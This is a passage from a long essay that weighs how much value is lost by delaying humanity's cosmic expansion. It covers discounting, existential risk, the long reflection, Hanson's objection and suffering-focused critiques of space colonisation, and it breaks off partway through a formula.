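Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a formula that helps to explain why the absolute and proportional counts feel so different. He pictures the value that humanity produces per year as a curve running from today until the end of its history, with the total value of the future as the area underneath. A delay moves the whole curve later. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as the death of the last stars, the delay costs about

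(v_τ − v₀) × δt

where v₀ is the value humanity produces per year now, v_τ is the value per year at the end and δt is the length of the delay. In effect, a century of delay replaces a century at the final level with an extra century at today's level.

The formula doesn't include the length of the future. If humanity lasts twice as long, a century's delay loses the same number of good lives, but they are half as large a share of the total (assuming the curve is mostly level). Assuming a long enough future can therefore make delay look trivial without reducing the number of lives lost.

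Ord also considers an end that people bring on themselves, for instance by inventing something fatal at a certain stage of their development. A delay then postpones the end along with everything else, so nothing is lost and humanity gains some extra years at today's level. This is little comfort to people who want to expand, because nothing anyone does will change when the galaxies recede or the stars burn out.

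The case for the absolute count convincingly shows that a growth-oriented negotiator shouldn't accept delay without getting something in return. If the safeguards will be ready after a hundred years, waiting one more year loses three galaxies for no benefit, and she should object to it. But the case doesn't show that she should refuse the first hundred years, because that depends on whether what she gets for them is worth the galaxies lost.

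### What each kind of value loses

Whether a person would lose even a small share of the value of expansion by waiting depends on her values. The table gives this share for different people, each judging the value by her own standards.

| What the person values | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good lives equally, whenever they occur, in proportion to resources | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
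| The same, but with diminishing returns (here, value grows as the square root of resources) | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Good lives, discounted at 0.01% a year | 1% | 63% | practically all |
| Good lives, discounted at 1% a year | 63% | practically all | practically all |
| People alive today, if they need nothing from other stars | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| People alive today, if they do need it and medicine gives them about 1,400 more years | 7% | 99.9% | all |
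| Being the generation that sets out, with today's lifespans | practically all | all | all |

The first two rows use Ord's rate of loss for galaxies. In the discounting rows, the delay moves the whole expansion later, and the loss from receding galaxies is too small to show up.

### Diminishing returns

Many people who like the idea of a galactic civilisation don't think two galaxies would be twice as good as one. They might value variety, for example, and expect the ten-billionth galaxy to add little that the others lacked. They lose even less by waiting. If value grows as the square root of resources, losing a small fraction of the galaxies loses about half that fraction of the value. If value has an upper limit that a single galaxy could nearly reach, losing distant galaxies hardly matters.

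However, her values also make expansion as a whole less important. If she thinks a wonderful civilisation around the Sun would already achieve more than half of everything worth having, then the rest of the universe can add less than half, and she is easy to bargain with because she has little at stake in expansion.

She also has to be fairly confident that the future will be long. A century without settlements is a negligible part of a trillion years. If she expected civilisation to end in 10,000 years from some external cause, the same century would be 1 per cent of the time available, however many galaxies remained.

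A view with diminishing returns is harder to hold than it may seem. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that, under certain circumstances, a wide range of theories that don't simply add up welfare end up agreeing with one that does, and can become sensitive to population size in the same linear way. Suppose that value depends, with diminishing returns, on the total number of good lives anywhere, and that vast numbers of them already exist elsewhere in the universe. Everything we could add would then cover only a short piece of the value curve, which would be nearly straight, so each additional galaxy would be worth almost as much as the last.

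That moves her up to the first row of the table, where a century's delay means a loss of 0.000002 per cent. The change greatly affects how much she cares about expanding at all, but has little bearing on whether she should agree to a delay.

Someone might also see increasing returns to resources, for example if she wants a single enormous project whose value grows faster than its size. If value grew as the square of resources, a century's delay would reduce it by twice the figure in the first row, which is still tiny. At the extreme, she might think the project ruined if even one reachable galaxy were missing. By that standard it was already ruined before people existed, because the expansion of space had long been carrying galaxies out of reach.

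### Discounting the future

Economists often give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same benefit today, so delaying all of cosmic expansion by a century loses about 63 per cent of its value. At 0.01 per cent a year, which most economists would regard as practically zero, it takes a delay of 10,000 years to lose the same share.

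Even at a much lower discount rate, anything above about one part in 5 billion a year, having everything happen later is a bigger loss than the galaxies that drop out of reach. The first row of the table therefore applies only to people who barely discount the future, if at all.

Ord argues against discounting value itself for coming later, because most of the usual reasons for discounting don't apply to it. Money now is worth more than money later because you can invest it, and because people will probably be richer later and need it less. Neither reason applies to a good life. People may also simply prefer good things to come sooner, but the experiments he cites suggest that they are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others, such as their own children or future generations. Most moral philosophers reject discounting value itself, as did some eminent economists, including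 Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey.

Another reason for discounting is that civilisation may not survive to enjoy the benefit. Ord rightly treats this separately, because it is a forecast that could change with what happens during the wait.

Some people will still discount the future, and for them the third premise of the argument is false. But if they discount at about 1 per cent a year, they can't care much about distant galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away. Even if a probe travelled there at the speed of light, a good life there would have less than 10^-10,000 times the weight of the same life today.

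People who discount the future care mostly about early expansion nearby. Even if probes travelled at the speed of light and the number of settled stars grew as the cube of the time since launch, which is about as fast as it could, a discount rate of 1 per cent a year would put about 99 per cent of the value within the first thousand years. A person with these values would be upset by a century's delay, but her dispute with the other side would be about the nearest stars. She could give up everything beyond the Milky Way and lose almost nothing she values.

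Someone who discounts the future but still cares about galaxies billions of light years away would need a discount rate of around one part in a billion a year. A century's delay would then lose her only 0.00001 per cent of the value she places on expansion. So discounters who would lose a lot from such a delay care little about most of the universe. At an intermediate rate of one part in a million a year, the nearest galaxies would matter to her, and she would lose 0.01 per cent from a century's delay and 1 per cent from 10,000 years. But it would be odd to settle on such a rate without working backwards from a desired answer.

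### People who are alive today

Bostrom devotes a section of *Astronomical Waste* to utilitarians who care about people who exist now or will exist anyway, but see no reason to create additional people. They don't count the lives that lost galaxies could have supported as a loss, because nobody is deprived by never being born. They object to a delay only if someone alive today would have benefited from an earlier launch.

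The launch date doesn't matter to someone who counts only people now living if none of them will survive long enough to use the resources of other stars. She would still think extinction terrible. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He thinks it would be hard to say whether she should work first on preventing extinction or on other great tragedies, such as world poverty and disease.

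But he doesn't think we can rule out such long lives. Medicine might stop people ageing, and given how bad technological forecasts have been, he thinks it would be unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough in our lifetimes below about 1 per cent. Even that chance could be astronomically valuable if the outcome is astronomically good. He concludes that this utilitarian should want advanced technology to arrive quickly, but she has to balance the risk that people will die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe will kill them all. A total utilitarian should always choose safety.

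A bargain to delay cosmic expansion need not delay the medicine that living people need to avoid dying of old age, because nobody has to launch a probe or leave Earth to get it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about when to launch AI systems that far surpass human beings, Bostrom (2026) considers what would happen if medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If that rate, about 0.07 per cent a year, stayed constant, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom relies on rejuvenation therapies to achieve this.

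Abundance doesn't require other stars either. By Ord's figures, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. An equal share of the Sun's output would give each person now alive roughly four thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses today. That would probably cover every present-day human need.

Bostrom suggests that advanced technology could give people a reason to want more. He observes that money soon stops adding much to a person's well-being today, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. With advanced technology, people might use resources to expand their minds or extend their lives indefinitely, and it isn't clear that the benefits would tail off. Someone who could become steadily wiser and happier by adding computing power might eventually have a use for more than one star.

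However, she would have to live long enough to receive it. If she has a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, her chance of dying is 7 per cent during a century's delay and 99.9 per cent during a delay of 10,000 years. These match the figures in the table because her risk of death works like a discount rate, and it has the same consequence. With an average of 1,400 years to live, she has practically no chance of benefiting from another galaxy, even if the launch is on time. For a realistic chance, she would need to expect to live for millions of years, perhaps by copying her mind to a computer and keeping backups, and she would then lose little by waiting a century.

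Bostrom finds something similar for AI. In most of his models, a short wait is best for living people, because around 170,000 people die every day. A longer wait would make sense if their death rate fell sharply first. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for AI to become safer, with less risk of dying than in a ten-year wait today.

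How the agreement defines the delay matters a great deal to people who care only about the living. If it stops only launches, they lose little or nothing. If the parties enforce it by holding back advanced technology in general, including medicine, more than 60 million people could die for every year that a cure for ageing comes late. No growth-oriented person with these values should agree to that, and many people on the other side wouldn't want it either.

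### Who gets to go

The argument also assumes that it doesn't matter who does the settling. Some people want a particular nation, religion or company to do it. They can accept a delay that everybody observes, since their group would still get the same share of a slightly smaller reachable universe. If only their group waited, it might lose everything, because a rival could take the nearest stars first. These people would therefore care much more about who has agreed to the delay than about how long it lasts.

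Others want their own generation to be the one that sets out. Someone who wants to be first can lose nearly all of what they wanted by arriving slightly late. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had been there about five weeks earlier. Scott was bitterly disappointed, although the pole was just as Amundsen had found it.

A hundred-year delay would deny almost every adult now alive the chance to go. Those who wanted to go won't be consoled that 99.999998 per cent of the galaxies will still be reachable. Nor will they be persuaded that nothing is lost overall, though an impartial observer might rightly say so, since some generation will still be the first to leave and will be just as proud as this one would have been.

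Other people find settling the universe admirable in itself, whoever does it. They may think a civilisation ought to be bold and outward-looking, as a person ought to be brave. Beckstead left these considerations of virtue out of his review. If they only want the voyage to happen eventually, they lose nothing from a delay with a definite end, and will mainly worry that it turns into a ban. But if they want to live in a civilisation that is setting out, each year of waiting is a year of living in a more timid one. They might also find it humiliating to need permission from people who think settlement is dangerous.

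The proportional argument doesn't apply to these people, because it measures the loss from delay as a fraction of the available galaxies, and what they value doesn't depend on the number of galaxies. Someone who wants their agreement will have to offer them something they do value, such as a part in building the ships.

### People who hold several of these values

People rarely fit into a single row of the table. A typical space enthusiast might believe that all lives matter equally whenever they occur, yet also feel that the next few generations matter more and hope to see a launch herself. How much she loses from a delay depends on how she combines these values.

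Someone might be half convinced by perfect patience and half convinced by discounting at 1 per cent a year. If she measures both views in the same unit, such as good lives, and adds them together, the patient view dominates because far more lives are at stake under it. A century's delay then loses about 0.000001 or 0.000002 per cent of the total. If she instead gives each view an equal vote, regardless of how much is at stake under it, the loss is the average of 0.000002 per cent and 63 per cent, which is nearly a third.

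Bostrom says only that mixed views might or might not lead to the same conclusions, depending on which views are mixed. If a person adds the views together, the one involving the largest numbers always determines the result, even if she thinks it is probably wrong. Giving the views equal votes avoids this, but then someone who mostly accepts the case for patience could still reasonably refuse to wait a hundred years.

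## What else can be lost or gained during the wait

A civilisation that delays its first launch by a century might destroy itself while it waits, or lose interest in expanding. It might also design faster probes and make better plans for the places they reach. To anyone who values later benefits nearly as much as earlier ones, almost any of these would matter more than the 300 or so galaxies that drop out of reach in the meantime.

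### What a little safety is worth

Bostrom would accept more than 10 million years of delay in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk. Ord thinks a year of delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of reaching the launch date by one part in 5 billion. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement would justify about 50 million years of delay, so Ord seems willing to accept five times as much delay as Bostrom for the same gain in safety.

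Bostrom and Ord don't really disagree, because Bostrom gives only a lower bound. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect would last years or decades, and 1 per cent of even one billion years is 10 million years. Ord used a measured rate, the yearly shrinkage of the affectable universe, which gives a larger and more exact answer.

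Bostrom also measures gains in safety in percentage points, while Ord measures them as proportional improvements in the chance of successful expansion. A percentage point is a larger proportional improvement when that chance is low, so a civilisation with worse prospects should be willing to wait longer for one. If the chance is already 99 per cent, one more point improves it by about 1 per cent, which is worth some 50 million years of delay at Ord's rate. If the chance is 50 per cent, one more point improves it by 2 per cent and is worth about 100 million years. At 10 per cent, the extra point is worth roughly 500 million years.

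### If waiting is dangerous

In these examples the delay makes civilisation safer, but a delay could also make it less safe, and then the same arithmetic would count against waiting. A century of delay that added one percentage point of risk would do as much damage as tens of millions of years of receding galaxies.

Let h be the extra chance, for each year of waiting, that civilisation never expands at all. It might die out, or it might survive and never get round to leaving. Let k be the share of reachable galaxies lost each year, about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each year then removes a fraction k + h of whatever expected value was left, so over T years the share lost is

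1 − exp(−(k + h)T)

Suppose h is one in a million per year, or only one in 10,000 per century. Waiting 10,000 years would then lose about 1 per cent of the expected value of expansion, compared with 0.0002 per cent from the loss of galaxies alone. Nearly all of the loss comes from h, which is about 5,500 times as large as k.

| Extra yearly risk of never expanding | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
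|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | practically all |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | practically all | practically all |

Someone who doesn't discount the future at all can therefore still have good reason to object to a long delay, because risk enters the formula in the same way as a discount rate. But people can reduce risk. If the risk h is one in a million, cutting it by a tenth saves about 550 times as much as stopping the galaxies from receding would. A growth-oriented negotiator might do better to ask the other side to help pay for safety during the wait than to bargain over its length.

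The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, but it may not. If the danger were one in 10,000 a year for the first century and negligible afterwards, waiting 10,000 years would lose about 1 per cent, hardly more than waiting a hundred. Someone who had agreed to wait a century would then have little reason to refuse the longer wait.

### Whether spreading out makes civilisation safer

h should include only the risk that waiting adds compared with expanding. An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would spare a self-sufficient settlement around another star, so that risk counts against waiting. h should exclude the risk of disasters that would also destroy the settlements, because launching early would not protect against them.

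It isn't obvious which disasters belong in which group. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's view in *The Precipice* that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they strike another. Ord thinks a few dangers, such as an AI with the wrong goals or vacuum collapse, would almost certainly affect every planet. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards at about the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. The essay accepts that vacuum collapse might affect every planet but questions whether AI would, since a sender alone couldn't transmit an AI to another world.

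The usual argument for spreading out is that some settlements would survive when others died out. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* uses a simple model in which settlements die out from time to time and survivors from elsewhere move back in. If new settlements appear and empty ones are refilled fast enough, the civilisation can last into the distant future, even if each settlement remains quite fragile.

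JordanStone thinks expansion would eventually raise the risk, because every new settlement is another place where somebody might start a disaster that spreads, such as vacuum collapse or a swarm of hostile self-replicating machines. With billions of independent settlements and billions of years, even a very unlikely disaster becomes almost certain.

A reader of his essay built a small model that includes both effects. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. Survivors can resettle a dead planet as long as at least one planet is left. Civilisation's chance of ending each century is about 10 per cent with one planet, about 1 per cent with two, and lowest with six, at about seven in a million. Beyond six, each extra planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the chance is 63 per cent.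 The inputs are arbitrary, so the model doesn't establish six as the right number of planets, but it does show how a little expansion could be safer than either none or a great deal.

Some readers suggested, more hopefully, that fast probes could outrun a disaster. But according to another reply to JordanStone, speeds don't simply add under relativity, so even probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light don't get out of each other's reach. If two probes leave home in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light, they move apart at about 0.94 times the speed of light, as measured from either of them. A signal from one could still catch the other, and so could vacuum collapse. At best the civilisation would survive as a thin shell that stays ahead of the destruction. Cosmic expansion will eventually put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but that will take on the order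 of a hundred billion years.

Other readers expect defence to beat attack, because an attacker light years away has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small spot, and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. Others suggest sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything catastrophic. These are reasonable replies to the worry about weapons and self-replicating machines. Nobody knows whether vacuum collapse can be triggered, but if it can, these replies don't help much, because there would be no warning and no defence.

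If JordanStone is right, h could be negative, meaning that waiting would make expansion more likely to succeed. Suppose a launch today had a 10 per cent chance of ending in ruin, and a century of work on how to govern the settlements would reduce this to 9 per cent. Waiting would then improve the expected outcome by about 1.1 per cent, roughly 600,000 times the share of galaxies lost to the delay.

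The bargain could also allow a few settlements within the Solar System while forbidding interstellar launches. If most of the protection comes from the first handful of independent settlements, as it does in the reader's model, the growth-oriented side would still get most of that protection. But JordanStone recalls an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would already be the point of no return, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and Earth couldn't control what it did.

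### Faster probes

Raising the top speed of probes from 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed of light would multiply the number of galaxies within reach by 4.1 (1.6 cubed). By Ord's table of losses, a civilisation could spend several billion years on that improvement and still reach as many galaxies as if it had left today with the slower probes. For probes that coast the whole way, the same increase would multiply the number by about 6.6, because the expansion of space takes away a smaller share of a faster probe's speed.

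Ord says a year of delay would be worth it if probes became faster by one part in 5 billion. But an improvement of one part in 16.5 billion would be enough, because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the probes' speed.

Braking is the main limit on speed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's study, nuclear fission can stop a probe moving at 50 per cent of the speed of light, fusion at 80 per cent, and antimatter at 99 per cent. A probe could also coast and let the expansion of space slow it down without using fuel, but its range would be shorter. Better brakes would therefore be among the most useful inventions to pursue during a delay.

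Armstrong advises anyone who wants to colonise the universe efficiently to take their time over research and then travel very fast. He thinks it would be worth waiting a million years for an extra 0.1 per cent of speed. By Ord's figures he is right, since the extra speed would add about 0.3 per cent to the number of galaxies that could be reached, while the wait would lose only 0.02 per cent. Armstrong makes an exception for the nearest galaxies, where starting early matters more.

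The physicist Andrew Kennedy studied a smaller version of this problem in 2006, using a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. A traveller who leaves too early will be overtaken by a later, faster ship, but she will never arrive if she always waits for a better one. If ship speeds grow by a constant percentage each year, she arrives soonest by leaving when the length of the trip in years equals one divided by the growth rate. With growth of 1 per cent a year, she should leave once the trip would take 100 years. A trip to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take 5 million years, so it makes sense to wait as long as speeds are rising by more than one part in 5 million a year, though they can't rise for ever because nothing can travel faster than light.

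Faster probes are not a gain from the bargain for the growth-oriented party unless an early launch would have interfered with a later one. Without the bargain, she could have launched slow probes now and fast ones later, and benefited from both. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the energy needed, she would easily have had enough energy for both launches.

But the same point means she loses less from a delay. Suppose one fleet could leave today at half the speed of light and another in 300 years at 0.8 times the speed of light. The second fleet would overtake the first 500 years into its own journey, about 400 light years from home, and would be first to arrive everywhere beyond that. So if the parties hold back the first fleet for a century and the second still leaves on time, they lose no distant galaxies and only postpone the settlement of a small patch of the Milky Way. Ord's loss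 of one part in 5 billion a year applies only when a delay holds up the fastest probes anyone will ever build.

The first fleet could settle nearby stars and use the resources there for research, which might make the faster probes ready sooner. This would matter if a lack of energy or material were holding the research back, but that is doubtful, since the Sun already emits tens of trillions of times as much power as humanity uses.

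### The long reflection

People could also use the wait to decide what to do with the galaxies. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have both proposed setting aside a period for this, which they call the long reflection. In Ord's version, humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. It would then think hard about what it wants before taking bold steps it might be unable to reverse, such as settling space.

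Supporters of a period of reflection have suggested very different lengths for it. Ord has suggested centuries or more, others tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has said it might take a million. At Ord's rate of loss, a million-year wait would lose only 0.02 per cent of the galaxies. If it were perfectly safe, a wait that long would be worthwhile if it improved the result by one part in 5,000. But if waiting added an existential risk of one in a million a year, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would be 63 per cent. That is a good reason to deal with existential risk first, as Ord proposes.

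Christiano estimates that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value of the future. That is about five times Ord's rate for galaxies, but a million-year reflection would still lose only 0.1 per cent. He imagined a much shorter wait of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and thought that even this might be unrealistic.

Waiting could prevent moral mistakes on a very large scale. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if people had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that today they might take factory farming. The essay also argues that acting on the wrong moral theory could waste most of the value of the future. For example, total utilitarians might fill the galaxies with enormous numbers of barely happy minds. On another theory, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold, and so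 many barely happy lives would be a terrible result.

According to the essay, the wait would not have to be a thousand years of armchair reflection, and Ord never meant the proposal to be that exact. Once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of reflection might achieve more than humans alone could in a millennium. If so, the loss of galaxies would be negligible, and even a fairly dangerous wait would soon be over.

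One reader of the essay replies that humanity might die out while it is reflecting, so it must limit how long it waits. The formula above implies that another year of reflection is worthwhile as long as it is expected to improve the outcome by a larger fraction than k + h. The first years of reflection will probably do the most good, and a civilisation that can't get h below one in a million should stop once another year improves the outcome by less than one part in a million.

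The same reader also objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience, in ethics as much as anywhere else. He would rather humanity reflected while it expanded. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* similarly argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. Both objections have merit, but a bargain that only forbids interstellar launches leaves plenty of room for experiments. People could still try new technologies, new kinds of society and perhaps new kinds of mind within the solar system, where others could watch how they turned out.

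### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the idea of a long reflection is dangerous. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he explains that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could undo except at enormous cost. Preventing this for centuries would require controlling far more of life than preventing a nuclear war or stopping an asteroid would. Hanson thinks such a system would deserve the name "world government".

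He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal and perhaps ideal. If leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the exit for ever. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, is just as sceptical. He suspects that even lowering existential risk enough to begin would require a global government or a single dominant power, and he wonders why people would want to stop after 10,000 years of collective philosophy.

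The formula can account for Hanson's worry, because h covers any way of never expanding, not only extinction. If a century-long pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the growth-oriented side would lose 1 per cent of the expected value, as much as it would lose to receding galaxies over a 50-million-year delay. For someone who believes that figure, how the pause ends matters far more than its planned length.

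Ord had anticipated part of this. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord says that a world government could increase existential risk by making totalitarianism global or locking in bad values. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. Hanson would presumably reply that such rules might prevent a war but couldn't hold back irreversible change in general.

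In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter agrees that the reflection sounds rather dystopian but thinks the alternatives are worse, especially if AI destroys humanity or competition between copied human minds wears away everything people now value. They add that most of history was very static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be better suited to a static society than Hanson supposes. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that he would prefer an unconstrained society of copied minds to a reflection that never ended, and that he isn't confident a period of reflection would lead to better rules. Another commenter suspects that the long reflection is too slow, because AI will probably have settled the most important questions long before several centuries have passed.

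Hanson's argument is convincing against a pause on everything, but much weaker against a delay in launching interstellar probes. He concedes that people might be able to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to consider especially important decisions. A ban on interstellar launches is about as limited as such an area could be, since it needn't stop anyone from changing their body, their beliefs or their form of government.

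Somebody would still have to enforce the delay, and how intrusive enforcement would be depends on how easy it is to launch a probe. A secret launch would be very hard at present, because accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes to half the speed of light takes more energy than humanity now uses in a year. A civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could supply that energy in about a millionth of a second, so inspectors might have to watch every large power source in the Solar System. That would still take far less surveillance than policing every irreversible change.

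### Losing territory to other civilisations

Another civilisation might also settle the galaxies while humanity waits. Bostrom notes that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that no one else will have colonised significant parts of it before we arrive.

A rough calculation shows how much territory we could lose to neighbours by delaying. It assumes that we and our neighbours in every direction expand at nearly the speed of light until we meet, and it ignores the expansion of space. Each year of delay then moves the border half a light year closer to us. If the border is a billion light years away, we lose about 1.5 parts in a billion of our territory per year of delay, roughly eight times Ord's rate. A century of delay would lose about 0.000015 per cent. The loss would be ten times larger if the border were only 100 million light years away, but still far smaller than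 the loss from a one-in-a-million yearly risk of never expanding.

Nobody knows whether such alien neighbours exist. If they do, the galaxies they take won't go to waste the way Bostrom's empty stars do. A growth-oriented person who thinks a good life is equally valuable whoever lives it would lose something only if the aliens used the galaxies less well than we would have.

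## What waiting is worth to the suffering-focused side

A delay by itself is worth almost nothing to the suffering-focused side, even though that side would be the one asking for it. If nothing else changes during a century's wait, the delay prevents only the suffering that would have occurred in the 300 or so galaxies that drop out of reach. Expansion into the billions of others still goes ahead. Any further benefit has to come from what people do with the time, and what they should do depends on how expansion would cause suffering.

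### How expansion could multiply suffering

Tomasik describes four ways space settlement could increase suffering. The first is by spreading wild animals. Settlers might make barren planets habitable and stock them with life, or send capsules of microbes to seed life across the galaxy. He thinks most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth, so creating more of them would add suffering. However, making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and he expects digital minds as capable as ours within a few hundred. Digital minds don't need habitable planets, so settlers may never create them.

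He also worries about suffering in simulations. A civilisation curious about alien life might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets, and in a detailed enough simulation the animals would feel pain. Rival powers might plan wars by simulating them, with soldiers realistic enough to suffer.

Some software might suffer without representing an animal or a person. A program that learns from reward and punishment could work enough like the pain system in a brain that we should count it as suffering. If such programs are useful, a large computer might run enormous numbers of them as small parts of other tasks, although nobody wants them to suffer.

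The fourth way is something nobody has thought of. Tomasik finds it plausible that most future suffering will come from a source that would totally surprise us.

Gottlieb is more hopeful about suffering that nobody intends. He points out that factory farms exist because they are the cheapest way to produce meat that people enjoy, and few people want the animals to suffer. If growing meat in a laboratory becomes cheaper, the suffering stops without anybody becoming kinder. Settlers would have a strong reason to develop such meat, since raising cattle in a space colony is impractical. This is a good argument about meat, but it works only where the humane method is also cheaper. If a pain-like process is what makes a program learn well, replacing it might make the program worse, and somebody would have to care enough about the suffering to accept that.

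Tomasik says that if he had to give a number, he would put the chance that colonisation causes more suffering than it reduces at 70 per cent. He reached this estimate without a model, by listing the ways expansion might reduce suffering and finding, for most of them, an opposite effect at least as large.

His best argument is that a civilisation in space could use far more energy than life on Earth does. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, and living things use a small fraction of that. A civilisation that collected all of the light and used it for computing could cause more suffering than Earth's animals do, even if its computing caused only a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy. This argument seems to support a figure well above 70 per cent. Gottlieb even calls it trivial that colonisation will increase suffering, because it will create so many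 more beings who can suffer.

The other 30 per cent includes some strange possibilities. Worse colonists might come from elsewhere if we stayed at home. Ordinary physical processes might also turn out to contain suffering, and an advanced civilisation could re-engineer those processes. Tomasik gives perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that large parts of the universe are full of such suffering.

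Neither figure measures the amount of suffering, which matters more for a bargain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, expansion could multiply total suffering by a huge factor if things don't go "right enough", even if nothing goes dramatically wrong.

### Torres, Deudney and Kovic

Three academic critics have made related arguments, mostly about war and government. The first, Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that a colonised universe would be violent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument, which borrows from the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that people without a common government fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a power strong enough to restrain everyone can stop them. Torres argues that no such power could work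 between the stars, so if we colonise space we can't rule out a catastrophic war.

In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres explains why distance would make peace between space settlements so hard to keep. Settlers would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, which would struggle to understand or trust one another. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would suspect that it was preparing to attack. A central government couldn't intervene in time, since even a signal takes 20 years to travel 20 light years. Threats of retaliation wouldn't keep the peace either, because with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible.

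Deudney makes a broader case in *Dark Skies* (2020). Gottlieb lists six dangers from the book. Expansion could lead to more violent wars, and it could make natural threats worse, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. It could weaken restraints on dangerous technologies and make totalitarian rule easier. Humans could diverge into groups alien to one another, and settlers could run into dangers nobody has imagined. According to *Not so dark skies*, a critical review in The Space Review, Deudney concludes that people shouldn't settle space at all, or should at least wait several centuries for human habits to improve.

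Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, is more favourable to expansion and calls it humanity's best bet for long-term survival. But he thinks some of the risks could do orders of magnitude more harm than all the good humanity could ever achieve. He concludes that someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness has a duty to make colonisation as safe as possible. Alvarez (2021), in a Spanish summary of the article with the same title, adds that Kovic thinks dealing with existing dangers first and colonising later could do more good than colonising sooner.

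Gottlieb doubts much of this. Cybernetic bodies and powerful AI will probably arrive whether or not anyone leaves Earth, so he doesn't see why expansion should be blamed for them. A network of bases across the Solar System would also be better at deflecting natural asteroids, which might offset the risk that somebody uses one as a weapon. He takes the risk of war between distant and very different peoples more seriously, and says there "really may be an issue here".

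Gottlieb also discusses an example from Kovic in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now. Another 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars are worse off still, with muscle disease and radiation damage. Gottlieb replies that if these lives are worth living, most moral theories rank this world above one in which only Earth is inhabited. The example therefore counts against colonisation only for people who give suffering much more weight than happiness. When pressed, he says, without much confidence, that we should colonise space.

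Others doubt the prediction of war. Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what the neighbours are doing 200 light years away, when the two peoples share no resources and rarely communicate. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calculates that a weapon capable of tearing the Milky Way apart would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. He also notes that messages cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, so Torres' worries about distance hardly apply there.

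These are good replies about war, but they don't answer the worry about simulations and suffering software. A settlement with no enemies can still fill a computer with miserable minds. Ćirković objects that Torres mentions the agony in such simulations and ignores the happiness. That is a fair complaint from someone who favors growth, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks happiness can't make up for agony.

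The critics also support different kinds of delay. Torres' main obstacle is the speed of light, which will not change, so the argument leads to a ban. Deudney's delay of several centuries makes sense if human habits can improve in that time. Kovic's position suits the bargain best, because he sees a duty to make expansion safer before people leave.

### Delay with nothing else changed

Torres writes that every second of delayed colonisation is "immensely desirable", and "the longer the delay, the better". Bostrom, by contrast, considers delay an astronomical waste. On his figures, a second of delay prevents about 10²⁹ simulated lives. If one in a million of those lives would have been terrible, that second prevents about 10²³ terrible lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to wait.

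But the total is larger in the same proportion. Suppose expansion would cause an expected amount of suffering S if it went ahead, that the chance of its going ahead is p if people launch now and q if they wait, and that waiting loses a fraction f of the galaxies. Suppose also that whatever people learn during the wait reduces the suffering per galaxy by a fraction r. Launching now leads to expected suffering of pS, and waiting leads to

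q(1 − f)(1 − r)S

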